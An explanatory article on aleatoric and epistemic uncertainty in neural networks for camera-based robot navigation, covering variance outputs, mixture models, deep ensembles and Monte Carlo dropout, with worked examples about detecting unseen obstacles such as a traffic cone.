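# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in robot navigation networks: detecting unseen obstacles from camera images

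## How a camera-driven robot steers, and two reasons it can be unsure

Camera-based navigation means guiding a robot through a building, a street or a yard using images from one or more cameras. Cameras are light, cheap and use little power, so they suit small drones and ground robots that cannot carry a laser scanner. In many of these robots, a neural network does some or all of the processing that turns images into motor commands. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers adjust the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Navigation networks are usually convolutional, which means they pass small learned filters across the image and combine the filters' responses into larger patterns.

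Such a network can fail when the robot meets something that was not in the training examples, and its output may look as confident as ever. Researchers therefore try to estimate how far the robot can rely on each output. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. For example, an indoor robot might learn to drive from recordings of people steering it along office corridors, with no traffic cone in any of the recordings. This robot would face both kinds of uncertainty, in different places.

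### Steering angles, collision probabilities and maps

The most direct design turns an image into a steering command. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) fed a convolutional network single images from a car's front camera and had it output 1/r, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero on a straight road, where the radius is infinite. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the network's output and the human driver's steering, using about 72 hours of driving. Good drivers seldom show how to recover from a mistake, so the team added images shifted and rotated away from the lane centre and altered the steering labels to bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical local drive, the car then steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. The team did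 not label road edges or obstacles in the images. The human steering angle was the only training signal, so a network trained this way learns about obstacles only to the extent that people steered around them in the recordings.

A second design predicts what would happen if the robot carried out a given plan. The network in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) takes the current image and a planned sequence of commands, and outputs the probability that the sequence ends in a collision. To make the training labels, the team cut the robot's past drives into short stretches and marked each one 1 if the robot hit something and 0 if it did not. Training minimised the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when the network gives a low probability to what happened. In flight, a planner scored 190 candidate trajectories for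 a small drone, executed the first step of the best-scoring one, and then repeated the process. The network was tiny and not convolutional, with two layers of 40 units reading a 16-by-16-pixel image, but the same scheme works with larger networks. *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues, 2022) scores a fixed library of manoeuvres in much the same way from depth images, and *MonoMPC* (2025) replaces the collision probability with a distribution over how closely the robot would pass the nearest obstacle.

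DroNet, a convolutional network still used on palm-sized drones, outputs a steering angle and a collision probability from the image alone, without a planned action sequence. The two outputs are trained on different images. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) lists about 39,100 images labelled only with steering and 32,200 labelled only with collision. In the drone described in *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine* (2019), the steering output sets the turn rate and the collision probability sets the forward speed.

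Other networks leave the driving to conventional planning software and supply it with a map. In free-space segmentation the network labels every pixel as drivable or not. People must first mark the training images pixel by pixel, which is so expensive that *Minimizing Supervision for Free-space Segmentation* (2017) looks for ways around it. A depth network instead estimates a distance for every pixel. Mizlish and Ben-Moshe (2026), in *Seeing to Drive on a Single Board*, trained a convolutional one for a model car carrying a Raspberry Pi, first to imitate the output of a far larger depth network and then on rendered scenes whose true depth they knew. Its output says which things are nearer but gives no metres. Those come from geometry. A point on the floor that appears at image row v lies at a distance

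Z = f·h / (v − c),

where h is the camera's height, f its focal length in pixels and c the row of the horizon. With their simulated camera, 13 cm above the ground and with a focal length of roughly 364 pixels, an obstacle whose base appears 40 rows below the horizon stands about 1.2 m away. The software collects such points in a grid of 5 cm cells, and a planner finds a path between the occupied ones. In tests that joined the real computer to a simulated yard, the car reached its goal without contact in 7.9 of 10 scenes on average, against 9.2 when the planner received the exact obstacle positions. Errors in perception account for most of that gap.

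### Why there is always an output

Each of these networks is a fixed function that turns any image of the right size into a steering angle, a probability or a map, whatever the image shows. A collision network computes an internal score y and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−y)), so a score of −4 becomes a collision probability of 1.8% whether the image shows a familiar corridor or a haystack. A segmentation network divides a total probability of 1 among the classes it was trained on, which include "something else" only if its designers added that class. Training constrains the outputs only for images like the training images, so the outputs for other images can be arbitrary.

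Bojarski and colleagues gave their steering network a picture of a forest with no road and examined its internal responses. The responses of the first two convolutional layers were mostly noise. The last layer still converts that noise into a turning radius, because that is the only output it can produce. Kahn and colleagues warn that a network trained to predict collisions may rate an unsafe place as safe when its inputs are wholly new.

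A high probability doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two photographs that a strong image classifier mislabeled, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty and the other as a stone wall with 88%. Both came from the classifier's standard test collection, so a classifier can be confidently wrong even when the input isn't unusual.

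### The fork and the cone

Suppose the corridor robot comes to a fork. In the recordings, drivers went left half the time and right half the time, and nothing in the images indicates which way they were about to go. The robot's uncertainty about which way to turn is aleatoric. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), whose definitions became standard for vision networks, describes aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, which remains however much data one collects. A thousand more recordings of the fork would show the same even split. Blurred images, sensor noise and deep shadow cause similar uncertainty in a depth network.

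The fork is also a hazard for a steering network with a single output, because one number cannot express "left or right, but not the middle". Suppose the training data contains equal numbers of left turns, labelled −0.5, and right turns, labelled +0.5, each a curve of 2 m radius. The output that minimises the average squared error is the mean, zero, which steers the robot straight into the wall between the two corridors. This happens even though the network has learned its data well.

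Many different settings of the weights would reproduce the corridor recordings equally well, but they might steer the robot differently when a traffic cone is in its path. One setting might make it swerve and another might make it drive on as if the path were clear, and the recordings give no basis for choosing between them. This is epistemic uncertainty, and recordings of people steering around cones would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with two questions: whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both answers, but can look up only the second in a dictionary.

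A single probability cannot show which kind of uncertainty is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the right forecast for heads is one half both when a coin is known to be fair and when every possible bias is equally likely. Likewise, a collision network that outputs 0.5 may have seen hundreds of similar moments, half of which ended in a crash, or it may have no relevant experience. At the cone, it may just as easily output 0.02. Researchers therefore estimate the two uncertainties separately. They usually use an extra output to estimate the noise and the disagreement between several networks to estimate the lack of knowledge.

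### The split depends on the model

Whether the uncertainty at the fork or the cone is epistemic or aleatoric depends on the model as well as the scene. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on the reliability of engineered structures, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a refined model could reduce it, and aleatory if not. If the corridor network is also told which room the robot is heading for, the fork is no longer ambiguous, so its uncertainty was aleatoric only for a network that receives just the image. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so some of the aleatoric uncertainty removed may return as epistemic.

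Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that can be "explained away given enough data", as Kendall and Gal put it, but the cone shows that the kind of data matters too. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. All the training examples come from one place, where the labels are coin flips. At a second place, the label equals a hidden fact that the first place gives no information about. The uncertainty about the second place stays at exactly one bit however many examples come from the first, but a single example from the second removes it. Corridors without cones correspond to the first place. If cones appear in one image in 10,000, another thousand images will probably contain none, so someone has to record cones deliberately. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore best understood as the part that *suitable* data would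 reduce.

Some researchers would go further and drop both terms. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that different authors use the two words for different things and that the field needs names for more than two concepts. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) would keep the terms, provided that authors state which resource (more data, more inputs or a richer model) could reduce the uncertainty. This is easy to state for the corridor robot, because its input is the camera image and its network stays the same, while its data may grow to include new places and objects.

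### New buildings, new objects and new paint

Learning from examples assumes that the robot will meet the same mix of images it trained on. Inputs that break this assumption are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, tie epistemic uncertainty directly to such inputs. Their example is a segmentation network trained only on outdoor scenes that must label an indoor one. For the corridor robot, the equivalent is a new building, where the floor, lighting and door spacing all differ at once and every part of the output becomes doubtful.

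A cone in a familiar corridor is a different problem, because almost everything else in the image is unchanged. *CARE* (Kim, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar case by running two large pretrained navigation models, NoMaD and ViNT, on a wheeled robot in a 24 m corridor. Each model reached the goal without a collision in all 10 runs. When 15 plastic boxes were placed in the corridor, in ten different arrangements, each model reached the goal in only half the runs, even counting runs in which the robot hit something on the way. The boxes were missing from the images that defined the route, but similar boxes may have appeared in the models' training data, so the result may understate the difficulty of a truly unseen obstacle.

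In the third case, someone repaints the walls green. The images no longer resemble the training set, but the change is harmless and the robot could drive exactly as before. The amount of change in an image is a poor guide to the danger. A cone 30 pixels wide and 40 high covers 0.4% of a 640-by-480 image, while the new paint may cover half of it. A warning system that measures only how unusual the image is could easily stop the robot for the paint and let it run into the cone.

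### Scoring a warning

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty estimate by having it trigger a warning above some threshold, then comparing the warnings with what the robot did. Suppose the corridor robot makes 100 runs and 20 end in a collision. If the warning sounds in 15 of those 20, the detection rate is 75%. If it also sounds in 8 of the 80 safe runs, the false-alarm rate is 10%.

Lowering the threshold might catch 19 of the 20 collisions but raise 32 false alarms, for a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run received a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The usefulness of a warning depends on how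 common failures are, but the curve and its area do not. If only 10 runs in 1,000 fail, a detection rate of 90% with a false-alarm rate of 10% produces 9 justified warnings and 99 needless ones.

A network is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the observed collision rates, so about 20% of the runs to which it assigns a collision probability of 20% should end in a collision. A calibrated network can still be useless as a warning. If it output 20% for all 100 runs above, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its ROC area would be 0.5. A calibration check also applies only to the conditions tested, so a check in corridors without cones doesn't show that the network is calibrated when a cone is present.

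## Learning noise from images: aleatoric uncertainty

Most networks that estimate aleatoric uncertainty have a variance output, an extra number that predicts how far the main prediction is likely to be from the true value. A depth network of this kind predicts a distance and a variance for every pixel. The variance is the square of the standard deviation σ, so a distance of 3 m with a variance of 0.04 m² means 3 m give or take about 0.2 m. The extra output adds almost no computing time, which matters on a small robot.

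### How the variance output learns

Nobody has to mark the training images with the correct amount of uncertainty. The usual labels, such as measured distances, are enough, because the loss (the quantity that training minimises) is lowest when the variance matches the errors. For one training example with error r, the difference between the label and the prediction, the loss is

r²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ².

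A large variance shrinks the first term, so errors add less to the loss. The second term rises with the variance, so the network cannot lower its loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. Apart from a constant, the sum is the negative logarithm of the label's probability density under a Gaussian distribution (bell curve) centred on the prediction.

If the predicted distance is wrong by r = 2 m, the loss is 2.00 when σ² = 1, 1.19 when σ² = 4 and 1.51 when σ² = 16. The loss is smallest when σ² = r², which is 4 here. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) gives the slope of the loss with respect to the variance as (σ² − r²)/(2σ⁴), which is negative when σ² is below r² and positive when it is above. Training therefore raises a variance that is too small for the error and lowers one that is too large.

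One error is not enough to estimate noise well, but the network tends to predict similar variances for images that look alike. For example, four similar views of a shiny floor might produce errors of 1, −1, 3 and −3 m. If they share one variance, the total loss is lowest when that variance equals the average squared error, 5 m². For views of a matt floor with errors of about 0.1 m, training would move the variance towards 0.01 m². The network thus learns to predict the typical size of the error from how an image looks.

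In practice, Kendall and Gal have the network output s = log σ² and write the loss as ½e^(−s)r² + ½s. Any real value of s gives a valid variance, and computing the loss never involves dividing by zero.

The variance also affects how the network learns its main prediction. Each example's influence on the prediction is proportional to r/σ², so an error at σ² = 16 has one sixteenth of the influence it has at σ² = 1. Examples that look noisy therefore have less influence, and so do mislabelled ones if the network can recognise them as unreliable. Kendall and Gal tested this on Make3D, a collection of outdoor photographs with laser-measured depths. Learning the variance reduced the average relative error from 16.7% to 14.9%, but the root-mean-square error, which depends mostly on large mistakes, stayed at about 3.9 m. Giving the hardest pixels less weight during training could easily produce this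 pattern.

Calling this variance "aleatoric" is partly a convention. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) points out that the variance reflects all of the remaining error, whatever its cause. If a network is too small to represent thin chair legs, its mistakes there raise the variance just as sensor noise would.

### Classes and collisions

A segmentation network chooses among classes, so it outputs no distance or angle that could be given a variance. It computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Kendall and Gal have the network also predict a noise level for each score. During training, the computer draws random noise of that size many times, adds it to the scores, applies the softmax to each noisy set and averages the probabilities. The loss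 is the negative logarithm of the average probability of the correct class. The repeated draws add little computation because the network runs only once for all of them.

Suppose the score for "drivable" exceeds the score for "not drivable" by 4. Without noise, the softmax gives "drivable" a probability of 98%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the gap lowers the average probability to about 82%. A network can therefore lower its confidence at a blurred kerb without changing which class scores higher, and a wrong label there adds less to the training loss.

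Entropy, −Σ p log p over the classes, is a common summary of the resulting uncertainty. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0.13 bits for the 98% answer, 0.68 bits for the 82% answer and 1 bit for an even split.

A collision network with a yes-or-no output needs no extra noise output, because once it has learned the right crash frequency, its predicted probability also gives the aleatoric uncertainty. If 30% of the training stretches that look a certain way ended in a crash, the cross-entropy loss for those stretches is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.3. An outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.3 and about 0.02 at p = 0.02.

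Jordahn and colleagues describe a related difference between yes-or-no predictions and numerical ones. A smooth classifier's score changes only gradually as the input changes. If it can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, then half a unit from the boundary between "crash" and "no crash" the probability must lie between 27% and 73%. Smoothness doesn't force a steering or depth network to be uncertain in this way. A predicted steering angle, for example, can change smoothly from left to right while its variance stays tiny throughout.

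### What the estimate picks out

On images similar to the training set, the variance output tends to be high where depth is hard to judge from a single picture. Kendall and Gal found high values at distant points, on reflective surfaces and along edges where one object partly hides another. Their segmentation network also had higher aleatoric uncertainty at object boundaries and on distant objects. This information is useful to a robot because its estimate of a distant doorway's position may be off by a metre, and a reflection in a polished floor may look like a wall that isn't there.

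The aleatoric estimate misses some mistakes, even in familiar surroundings. In one of Kendall and Gal's street scenes, the network failed to segment the footpath, and the aleatoric estimate stayed low there while the epistemic estimate rose. In *f-Cal*, Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2021) show a car detector trained with the standard loss that gave small variances for half-hidden cars, even though it could not have located their outlines precisely.

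### Errors with long tails: maps for indoor navigation

The loss above assumes that errors follow a Gaussian distribution, in which large errors are very rare. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails. The chance of an error larger than four standard deviations is about 1 in 16,000 under a Gaussian and 1 in 290 under a Laplace. The Laplace loss is |r|/b + log b, where r is the error and b is the scale of the errors. It grows linearly with the size of the error rather than with its square, so a few gross mistakes distort the training less. Kendall and Gal used this loss in their depth experiments because it usually worked better.

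Verdoja, Lundell and Kyrki (2018), in *Deep Network Uncertainty Maps for Indoor Navigation*, compared Laplace and Gaussian error distributions on a robot that uses a 2D laser scanner instead of a camera. Such a scanner misses glass walls and measures a table only at the height of its beam. An existing convolutional network corrected the scans by estimating the distance to the nearest obstacle the robot could hit, at any height, in each of 128 directions. The team left that network unchanged and trained a second one to predict the scale of its errors. On new recordings from two floors of the same building, the Laplace version achieved average log-likelihoods of 1.65 and 3.25, compared with −1.42 and 1.48 for the Gaussian version. Higher values mean that the predicted distribution fits the actual errors better.

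The team then built maps from the distances and scales. If the true distance to an obstacle were known, the map cells in front of it would be free, the cells just behind its surface occupied, and those farther back unknown, with an occupancy probability of 0.5. Verdoja and colleagues averaged this pattern over the predicted distribution of distances. A precise prediction produces a sharp wall in the map, and an uncertain one produces a gradual rise in the probability of occupancy. They cut the distribution off at four times the scale on either side, because with infinite tails even a precisely measured wall would appear slightly too far back. The team gave each scan a weight of only 1% when updating the map, since successive scans are nearly identical and would otherwise add up to false certainty.

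In a simulation of one of the floors, the robot planned 400 paths on each map, and the team counted the paths that hit an obstacle invisible to the laser:

| Map | Paths with a collision, of 400 |
|---|---|
| Laser map without uncertainty | 23 |
| Gaussian errors | 71 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76 |
| Laplace errors | 0 |

Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates epistemic uncertainty, gave variances that grew with the predicted distance, so nearby readings looked certain whether or not they were right. The Gaussian map was also overconfident, and adding it to the plain map tripled the number of collisions, so a poorly fitted uncertainty estimate can be worse than none. The Laplace map's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training scans came from the same floors and the obstacles did not change.

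### One peak at a fork

At the fork described earlier, half the drivers steered −0.5 and half +0.5. A network with a variance output still predicts the mean, zero, and since every error is then 0.5 in size, it learns a standard deviation of 0.5. The large variance correctly indicates uncertainty, but the bell curve peaks at zero, the command that steers toward the wall between the corridors. It gives 38% of the probability to commands between −0.25 and 0.25, which no driver used. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) describes the same problem with an obstacle that some drivers pass on the left and others on the right.

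The network can solve this by predicting several bell curves, each with its own mean, variance and weight. The probability density of a command y is then Σ πₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²), where the weights πₖ add up to 1 and N is the Gaussian density. The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum at the driver's actual command. Two narrow curves at −0.5 and +0.5, each with weight ½, describe the fork accurately, and the robot can steer by the mean of one curve instead of the average of both.

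Amini, Rosman and colleagues (2018) built such a network for a full-size car in *Variational End-to-End Navigation and Localization*. It predicts up to three curves from camera images and a rough street map, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary curves. After training on 25 km of suburban driving, it used one curve for following a lane and several at forks and intersections. If the map also marks the intended route, a further output gives a single steering command that follows it. The marked route removes much of the ambiguity, as the corridor robot's destination does. With the route marked, the system drove the car along a 1 km test track with nine intersections that were absent from the training data.

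### Training the mean and the variance together

Examples that look noisy have less influence on training, so a network can also neglect examples that are merely difficult. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a sine curve carrying very little noise. A network trained on squared error alone learned the curve in about 100,000 updates. A network trained with the variance loss had still not learned it after 10 million, because it had fitted part of the curve and treated the rest as noise.

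The cause is a feedback loop. Early in training, the network happens to fit some regions better than others, and its predicted variance adapts to the errors in each. Once σ² ≈ r², an example's pull on the prediction, r/σ², is roughly 1/r. An example with an error of 0.01 then pulls ten times as hard as one with an error of 0.1, although the second needs more correction. The well-fitted regions keep improving, while the others receive less and less weight. In a task that involved predicting how a pushed object would slide, the neglected examples were the most important ones because they captured the physical interaction. The same could happen in a navigation network if only a few recordings show people swerving around an obstacle.

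Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by σ^(2β), which they treat as a constant when computing the updates. With β = 0 the loss is unchanged, and with β = 1 the network learns the mean as it would from squared error alone. They recommend β = 0.5 as a compromise. On indoor depth images, this lowered the root-mean-square error only from 0.385 to 0.379 and worsened the log-likelihood from −4.5 to −7.5, so the benefit for a camera-driven robot may be small.

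In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2023) go further by removing the variance from the updates of the mean and preventing the variance output from changing the layers that the two outputs share. They prove that the mean then learns exactly as it would without a variance output. Jordahn and colleagues caution that layers trained only for the mean may discard information that the variance needs. For example, a steering network might ignore brightness because brightness does not change the average command, even if drivers steer less steadily in the dark.

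Jordahn and colleagues also doubt that the original problem is common. In their experiments, existing methods predicted the mean well if training continued until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that earlier teams stopped too soon because they monitored the log-likelihood instead. They did see a different failure, which occurs when a large network fits every training label exactly, including the noise. The training errors then vanish, which drives the predicted variance towards zero.

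Their remedy is to train the mean first and then fit a simple variance output on data the network has not seen. In a test on molecules, 200 such examples were enough to beat networks that had learned both outputs together. Even the variances that were too small often ranked the examples correctly, and a single scaling factor corrected their size. Wrong scaling does not change a warning's ROC area, which depends only on the ranking, but it affects a planner that uses the standard deviation to decide how many centimetres to keep clear of a wall.

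Bhatt and colleagues correct the scale during training instead. They divide each error by its predicted standard deviation and penalise the network when the distribution of these ratios across a batch departs from a standard normal distribution. On street images, this cut the calibration error of a depth network about thirtyfold, while the root-mean-square depth error rose from 2.85 to 2.91 m. They assume that the robot sees only images like those in the training set.

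### Away from the training images

All of these remedies adjust the variance only where there are labels to compare it with. Elsewhere, the variance is as unconstrained as the network's other outputs. For example, if no recording contains a traffic cone, a corridor with a cone in it adds nothing to the loss. The network may well predict a low variance for that corridor, because the cone is close, matt and sharply outlined, and the network has learned to associate such features with small errors.

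Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, showed the effect on a wavy curve with data only between 0 and 10. Outside that range the predicted mean was wrong, but the variance did not rise. They redesigned the output so that the variance moves towards a high preset value as an input gets farther from a set of points representing the training data. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) reaches a similar result by adding artificial unfamiliar inputs during training. Both approaches worked on simple curves, where "far from the data" has an obvious meaning. For camera images, someone must first choose a measure of distance, and simply comparing pixels would not work, as the example of the repainted corridor shows. Kendall and Gal accordingly rely on epistemic uncertainty to recognise unfamiliar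 images.

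## Measuring disagreement between networks: epistemic uncertainty

Networks that fit the corridor recordings equally well may still steer differently in front of a traffic cone. Researchers therefore estimate epistemic uncertainty by running several networks, or several altered copies of one network, on the same image and measuring how much their outputs differ.

### The weights that the data leave open

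The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. Before training, a prior distribution gives every possible setting of the weights W a probability. The training data D then raise the probability of settings that predict the labels well and lower that of the others. The result is the posterior distribution p(W | D). The Bayesian prediction for a new image x is an average over all settings, in which each counts in proportion to its posterior probability:

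p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW.

Suppose a steering network had only two weights, a and b, and computed its angle as a·(wall) + b·(cone). "Wall" measures where the corridor walls appear in the image, and "cone" is 1 if the image contains a cone and 0 otherwise. Enough recordings of empty corridors determine a almost exactly. They give no information about b, because "cone" is zero in all of them, so the posterior for b is the same as the prior. If that prior is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10°, the steering angle in front of a cone also has a standard deviation of about 10°, while the angle in an empty corridor is almost certain because b has no effect there.

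Real networks have thousands or millions of weights, so nobody can compute the integral exactly. Practical methods replace it with an average over a few networks, and they differ mainly in how they produce those networks.

### Three ways to obtain several networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks that start from different random weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five. Each network trains separately on the whole data set, in its own random order. For numerical outputs, it uses the variance loss described earlier. The loss has many low points, so the networks end up with different weights. The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of the five predicted distributions. In a test with 20 training points on a noisy cubic curve, combining networks improved the uncertainty estimate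 most at points far from the data.

In the two-weight example, training never changes b, so each of the five networks keeps its own random starting value and they disagree about the cone. A common training penalty called weight decay would remove that disagreement. It pulls every weight towards zero, and nothing in the training data would counteract that pull on b, so b would shrink to zero in all five networks and none would react to the cone.

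A bootstrapped ensemble trains each network on a different sample of the data, made by drawing N times at random, with replacement, from the N examples. A given example appears in a sample at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 63% for large N. Where examples are scarce, the networks' outputs depend on which ones each network received. If only one example contains a cone, about 37% of the networks train without it. If ten do, only about one network in 22,000 trains without any. If none do, resampling creates no differences in what the networks learn about cones, so any disagreement about them has to come from the random starting weights.

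Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse, and note that it leaves each network training on only 63% of the distinct examples. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless combined bootstrapping with dropout in their collision network, because they expected networks trained on resampled data to disagree in new environments.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique meant to prevent overfitting. It sets a random selection of units to zero at each training step, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They run the network T times on the same image, with a new random selection each time, and use the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their variance as the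 model's uncertainty. The method also works on existing networks if they were trained with dropout.

The dropout runs sample thinned versions of a single set of weights. A network with 1,000 units has 2^1000 such versions, but they all share the same learned filters. In the two-weight example, dropout would switch b on and off, so the spread in front of the cone would depend on the value of b this network happened to have, and would be zero if b were zero.

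### Splitting the total variance

If each network also has a variance output, a short calculation separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². Pick one of the networks at random, then draw a steering angle y from its bell curve. For network m, the average of y² is σₘ² + μₘ². Averaging over the networks gives mean(σₘ²) + mean(μₘ²). The variance of y is the average of y² minus the square of the average of y, so

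Var(y) = mean(σₘ²) + [mean(μₘ²) − (mean μₘ)²].

The first term is the mean of the predicted variances and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The term in brackets is the variance of the predicted means and estimates epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal use the same formula with dropout runs in place of separate networks. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) applies it to predicted positions of cars, with each term a 2-by-2 covariance matrix that covers both coordinates of a car's position on the road.

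Take five networks that steer in degrees, each with a predicted variance of 4:

| Situation | Predicted means (°) | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 4, 5, 5, 6, 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Cone ahead, networks disagree | −10, 12, 3, −6, 16 | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| Cone ahead, no network reacts | 4, 5, 5, 6, 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

In the familiar corridor, the average command is 5° and the squared deviations from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Their mean, the epistemic variance, is 0.4. When the networks disagree about the cone, the average command is 3° and the squared deviations are 169, 81, 0, 81 and 169, so the epistemic variance is 100. The total standard deviation rises from 2.1° to 10.2°. An alarm that triggers at an epistemic variance of 10 would stop the robot, but one that used only the networks' variance outputs would not. Following the average command would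 steer the robot almost straight ahead, toward the cone.

In the last row, the alarm does not go off. The five networks have the same design and training data, so they can easily miss the same obstacles. For example, they may all steer by the line where the wall meets the floor. A cone in the middle of the corridor leaves that line visible, so all five outputs stay near 5°. A low epistemic estimate therefore shows only that the networks agree, and adding more networks of the same kind may not help.

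An estimate from five networks is also rough. If the outputs follow a bell curve, the standard error of the estimated variance is about √(2/(T − 1)) times the true variance for T runs, which is 71% for five runs and 20% for fifty. Dividing by 4 instead of 5, the usual correction for a small sample, changes the epistemic terms to 0.5 and 125. This correction hardly matters when the two situations differ by a factor of 250, but it could matter near the alarm threshold. The algebra is exact, but it doesn't guarantee that in practice one term responds only to noise and the other only to missing knowledge.

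### Collision probabilities and entropy

For a network that outputs probabilities, entropy can take the place of variance. Let pₘ be the collision probability from network m, and H(p) the entropy in bits. Then

H(mean pₘ) = mean H(pₘ) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The mean of the separate entropies is the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of network, which is how much we would learn, on average, about which network to believe by seeing the outcome. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) names both mutual information and the variance as measures of epistemic uncertainty for dropout runs.

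The same total uncertainty can split differently into aleatoric and epistemic parts. If ten networks all output 0.5, their average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, so I = 0 and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If five output 0 and five output 1, the average and total are the same, but each network is certain, so the whole bit is epistemic. If five output 0.1 and five output 0.9, the total is still 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 bits are epistemic.

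Probabilities near 0 or 1 can hide disagreement between networks. Suppose five collision networks compute internal scores of −4, −5, −8, −11 and −12. The scores have a standard deviation of 3.2, but the resulting collision probabilities are all below 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The mutual information is about 0.007 bits. Kahn and colleagues therefore measure the spread of the scores before converting them to probabilities. However, this spread also includes differences of little practical importance, such as that between −12 and −20, which both mean almost no chance of a collision.

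### Dropping whole feature maps in a steering network

In a convolutional network, each filter produces a feature map, a grid of its responses across the image. Neighbouring values in the grid are often similar, so setting one of them to zero removes little information. Spatial dropout instead sets whole maps to zero, so a run might lose every response of one edge filter.

*Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018) compares spatial and ordinary dropout in a steering network for a Toyota Prius. The network had five convolutional layers and then four fully connected ones, and it predicted an inverse turning radius from a single camera image. The team collected more than seven hours of driving on different roads and in different weather. Spatial dropout made training converge faster. It also did better on a score that penalises large errors made with low uncertainty, where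 lower is better, with 1.74 against 2.67 for ordinary dropout. The networks ran in real time on the car's computer.

The estimated uncertainty was higher in tight turns than on straight roads, and tight turns were rarer in the data. The team took this as evidence that the estimate rises where training data are scarce. The reported results concern road curvature, so they don't show how the estimate would respond to an unseen obstacle.

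### Objections to Monte Carlo dropout

Gal and Ghahramani show that training with dropout before every weight layer is mathematically equivalent to approximating a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. In one test, they trained networks on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to predict values far beyond it. The predictions were nonsensical with or without Monte Carlo dropout, but with it they varied widely between runs, which indicated that they were unreliable.

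Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, argue that the approximation is too poor to be called Bayesian. The approximate posterior contains only the trained weights and copies of them with some weights set to zero. In a demonstration with ten weights, this gave 2^10 = 1,024 possible functions. None of them was the function that had generated the data, so the approximate posterior gave the true function zero probability. The rule of zeroing weights determined the positions of the 1,024 functions, regardless of what the data left uncertain.

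A robot's warning system needs the spread in predictions to be larger on images where the robot is likely to fail, and even a crude approximation of the posterior might provide that. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest viewing dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights, which involves no Bayesian claim. They add that any sensible posterior must depend on the data, which is hard to reconcile with a dropout rate chosen without reference to them.

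Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, turn that remark into a calculation. Their simplest network adds up K weights, drops each with probability q, and learns to output the average label ȳ. After training, the variance of its dropout runs is

K q(1 − q) ȳ² / (K(1 − q) + q)².

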